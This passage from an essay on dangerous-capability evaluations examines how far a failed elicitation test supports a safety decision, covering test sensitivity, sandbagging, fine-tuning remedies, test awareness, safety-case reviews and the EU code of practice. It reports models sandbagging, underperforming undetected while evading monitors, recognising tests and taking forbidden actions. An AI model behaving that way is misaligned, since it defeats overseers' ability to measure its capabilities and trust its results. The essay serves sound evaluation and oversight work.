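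This problem occurs in real safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists possible flaws in one such case, including that two claims about what the model cannot do rest on the same method, proxy testing, in which a safer or easier task stands in for the dangerous one. The two claims together may therefore have little more support than one would have alone.

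The sensitivity is also an estimate. For a method that found 11 of 11 planted skills, the lower confidence limit is 72 per cent. If the sensitivity were that low, one failed search would leave an 11 per cent probability that the model has the skill. For a method that found 2 of 2, the limit is 16 per cent, and a failed search at that sensitivity would leave a probability of 26 per cent, only slightly below the prior.

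People may also start with different estimates of how likely the model is to have the capability. If a search with 50 per cent sensitivity fails, someone who started at 5 per cent should drop to about 3 per cent, and someone who started at 80 per cent should drop to about 67 per cent. A tester who publishes the sensitivity lets each of them calculate this.

### When elicitation gives an upper bound

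In *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, Clymer sets out what must be true before a developer can treat the best elicited score as a ceiling on what the model will do in use. To bound what human attackers could achieve, the developer mainly has to compare the attackers' skills and resources with the red team's. It is harder to rule out that the model performs worse in the test than it would in use. Clymer considers this problem for deployments where the model and its surroundings stay the same.

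One approach is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to help with any request. For its score to be an upper bound, three claims must hold:

1. The developer has listed all the plausible reasons why the model might underperform.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of them.
3. Any that remain are unlikely.

The list may be incomplete. The second claim is strongest for habits that appear across many tasks, such as an aversion to harm, because helpful-only training can include some dangerous tasks and correct the habit there. Even so, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though it doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

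The third claim mostly concerns sandbagging on a few strategically important tasks. Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence against this: the model can't think of sandbagging as a strategy, its scores follow the trend from smaller models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its low scores on them will stand out, and if it sandbags on many, ordinary training may remove the behavior. This reasoning is weak where nobody knows what score to expect, for example on a test of whether a model can alter its own internal activity to fool a probe.

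Clymer also thought that models could barely reason about deceiving a tester, but that has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform strategically without being detected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. This doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted, but a developer can no longer assume that it can't.

The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, which requires a different set of claims.

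| What must be true | How it can fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks | There are few training tasks, or they differ from the test tasks | Use more tasks, and make the two sets more alike |
| Training penalises underperformance | The graders can't recognise the model's best work, or the demonstrators can't match it | Use reinforcement learning to explore strategies that people wouldn't demonstrate |
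| Training removes what it penalises | There are too few examples, or the model underperforms so rarely that correcting it barely affects the training score | Collect more examples, and try the method on models with planted skills |

For the first claim, Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, that task has a 50 per cent chance of being in the test set, where training never touches it. If it sandbags on three, the chance that all three are in the test set is about 8 per cent. So this method is much better at removing broad underperformance than narrow.

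Making the tasks alike may not be enough. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from text that people wrote, whereas in the test it writes its own. A model that can tell the difference could imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still underperform in the test. Clymer relays Fabien Roger's suggestion to insert human-written passages at irregular points in the model's own text, so that the model can't predict whose words come next.

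Human demonstrations can also teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent trained to imitate the experts might check its score less often and do worse.

Training that penalises underperformance may not remove it. A model might acquire the ability to learn during a month-long task as a side effect of training on shorter tasks, and developers might have no way to train that ability directly. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying strategies that work, so that training never rewards them. Clymer thinks developers could often prevent this by telling the model which strategy to use and checking that it does.

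There are also reasons to think training could stop a model from sandbagging. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so a few examples may be enough to teach it, just as a few are enough to remove refusals. The test may also differ from real use in only a few cues, which would leave little for training to correct. Clymer recommends trying the method on models built to underperform, but notes that a model able to interfere with its own training could also underperform on those trials.

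All this gives the developer an upper bound on the model's score, but not on the harm the model could cause. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that such harm would require situational awareness (knowledge of the model's own circumstances) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and that its tests showed the model lacked at least one of these.

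The reviewers replied that people have caused severe harm without stealth. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. In 2012, a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. If a misaligned model could do damage in the same way, even a perfect test of stealth wouldn't rule out severe harm.

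### Can a failed test support a decision?

Sceptics focus on the elicitation gap, the difference between the best score testers have obtained and the best that anyone could obtain. Nobody can measure this gap directly, because that would require a better method than the testers have. If a model decodes at most 20 messages in 100 during testing, its real limit could be 25 or 95. On this view, no test that looks only at inputs and outputs can rule out a dangerous capability.

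Reviews of companies' safety arguments give some support for this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* says that many of the flaws it lists would defeat an argument based on inability alone. They matter less in the case it examines, which relies mainly on other safeguards, and the paper says there is good reason to drop the inability argument altogether. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework only 50 per cent for its account of elicitation, because the framework names prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools but offers no evidence that these match the efforts of likely attackers.

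The usual reply is that a developer needs to know whether people with realistic resources are likely to reach a dangerous score before the next round of tests, not whether every possible method would fail. Testers can estimate this by measuring how scores rise with effort. Suppose the best of 2 prompts decodes 12 messages in 100, the best of 20 decodes 17, and the best of 200 decodes 22. Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 5 messages, so an attacker who tries 100 times as many prompts as the testers might reach 32. If the dangerous level is 50, that leaves a margin of 18.

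However, the trend may not continue. In the grafting experiments, accuracy stayed low until the intervention was past half its full strength, then rose sharply. A new method can also raise scores suddenly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99 per cent with an adapted one. If 90 per cent had been the dangerous level, a tester using the standard setup and a safety margin of 25 points would have wrongly cleared the model. The standard setup is deliberately minimal, so people testing for dangerous capabilities should do better, but a margin chosen without evidence could easily be too small.

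The sceptics are right that no failed test justifies saying "the model cannot do this", but ignoring failures altogether would wrongly treat a model that failed a sensitive search like one that nobody had tested. Whether a bounded claim with a margin is enough depends largely on whether the developer can withdraw the model later. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for better methods, test again and withdraw the model, but once the weights are published this is no longer possible, and the claim would have to cover every method that anyone invents later.

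### How developers and the EU word their claims

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 states its conclusions with different levels of confidence. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and treats Mythos 5.1 as though it does. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic has determined, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this one, but has still restricted access to some biology research functions. The helpful-only version scored within the range of concern on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic calls that result "inconclusive" because models now score near the top of the test and its targets were simulated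 people.

The evidence for the negative finding on new weapons is mixed. Experts who worked with the model found that it rarely had new ideas, overstated what its designs could achieve and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. But most of them used a helpful-only version, in which Anthropic says these weaknesses may be more pronounced. If so, removing the refusals made the model look less capable in other ways. Anthropic's scientists also found that they needed their expertise to ask questions that drew out useful information, so less skilled testers might have underestimated the model.

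Some negative claims rest on a comparison with another model. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic, 2026) says the model doesn't cross the threshold for automating AI research because it is less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This comparison saves work, but it depends on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5 being correct and on testers having elicited both models equally well.

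OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company is "treating" three models as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, and that "none of them reach" its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The negative statement needs hedging more than the positive one, because one success can prove that a model has a capability, but no number of failures can prove that it lacks one. The word "treating" suits a decision made under uncertainty, and it would suit a negative result too.

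A negative claim also depends on the wording of its threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for changing its threshold for new weapons from significant help to attackers to only the ability to replace scarce experts. He calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and the change a weakening of the company's policy. A model could be below the new threshold but above the old one, so a reader can't compare "not crossed" in two system cards without checking each threshold's wording.

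The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about what developers must do and report. Following it is voluntary, since companies can show in other ways that they comply with the law, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission's powers of enforcement begin. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code commit not only to match the elicitation methods of likely misusers but also to:

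- minimise deception by the model during tests, and give it tools and software like those it will have in use;
- give testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, with 20 working days being appropriate for most tests;
- include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, for later gains in capability and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
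- report how they elicited the model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold.

These duties cover most of what a reader would need to judge a negative result. The main weakness is that the margin only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. The code sets no figure for the margin and no minimum sensitivity for the tests.

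### Models that recognise tests

Part of the detection assumption is that the model isn't underperforming on purpose. This is harder to defend if models can tell when someone is testing them. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs of test awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined conversations that its monitors had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. In one simulation, the model spent many months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. According to the tool, the model represented the conversation as a graded exercise, although neither side had mentioned grading. The findings don't show how often this happens, because Anthropic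 chose flagged conversations. The tool's descriptions also may not always be accurate.

A model can recognise a test without sandbagging. In some of Anthropic's examples, the model seemed to recognise a test and behaved well, and in others it took a forbidden action anyway. Awareness is a direct problem for tests of propensity, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the model may behave differently when it believes nobody is testing it. For tests of skill, awareness matters only if it makes the model underperform. The figure of 41.1 per cent therefore doesn't mean that tests miss that share of capabilities.

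Anthropic also looked for sandbagging directly. Another model read 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for signs of it. By the earlier calculation, 0 in 800 would put the rate at no more than about 0.4 per cent, but only for sandbagging that the grader can recognise. A model could underperform in every transcript without writing anything suspicious, and reading more transcripts wouldn't reveal it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* makes a similar criticism of an earlier check on 1,000 transcripts. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that this will remain true, and expects it to fail when the risk is greatest.

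In terms of the earlier table, underperforming whenever a model recognises a test creates a blind spot shared by all the tests it recognises. If 10 per cent of capable models would underperform in all the tests for this reason, the probability of a hidden skill can't fall below 4 per cent, however many tests the model fails. If only 1 per cent would, the limit is 0.4 per cent. Evidence that the model isn't sandbagging can therefore be more useful than another failed test. To look for such evidence, a tester could, for instance, fine-tune the model on correct answers or compare its scores when the signs of testing are more or less obvious.

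OpenAI revised the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication. The revision added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI was referring to misbehaviour, but the same caution applies to a failed search for a capability.

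### A negative result with an expiry date

A failed test becomes weaker evidence as elicitation methods improve. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind has an alert threshold for each critical level of capability. If a model doesn't reach the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. The reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve some of these abilities because the abilities make a product more useful. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

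The safety margin can help to set the expiry date. Suppose new methods have been adding about 3 points a month to the scores of comparable models, and the margin is 19 points. The margin would then last about six months. For a model that did poorly on the cipher, the full statement might read:

> From 1 to 26 June 2026, three testers tried to get Model M to decode messages in cipher C. They used the original weights without filters or outside tools, and tried 200 prompts with up to 20 solved messages each, and fine-tuning on up to 1,000 solved messages. The best result was 22 correct out of 100 new messages (95% range: 15 to 31). Before testing, they had set the level of concern at 50 correct. The same procedure found the skill in 18 of 20 comparable models that other researchers had trained to hide it. For a reader who thought there was a 30% chance that Model M could reach 50, the chance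 is now about 4%, or 12% if the procedure finds the skill in only 68% of such models, the lowest rate consistent with those 20 trials. The testers are treating Model M as below the level of concern for users with similar methods and resources. They have not ruled out success by other methods, or deliberate underperformance of a kind that the 20 models did not include. This result expires on 26 December 2026, or sooner if anyone publishes the weights, connects the model to outside tools, raises a comparable model's score by 10 points or more with a new method, or finds evidence that Model M recognised these tests and underperformed.

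When the result expires, the testers should apply the newer methods to the same weights. If the score rises from 22 to 35, the elicitation gap in June was at least 13 points, and the testers can use that figure to set the next margin.
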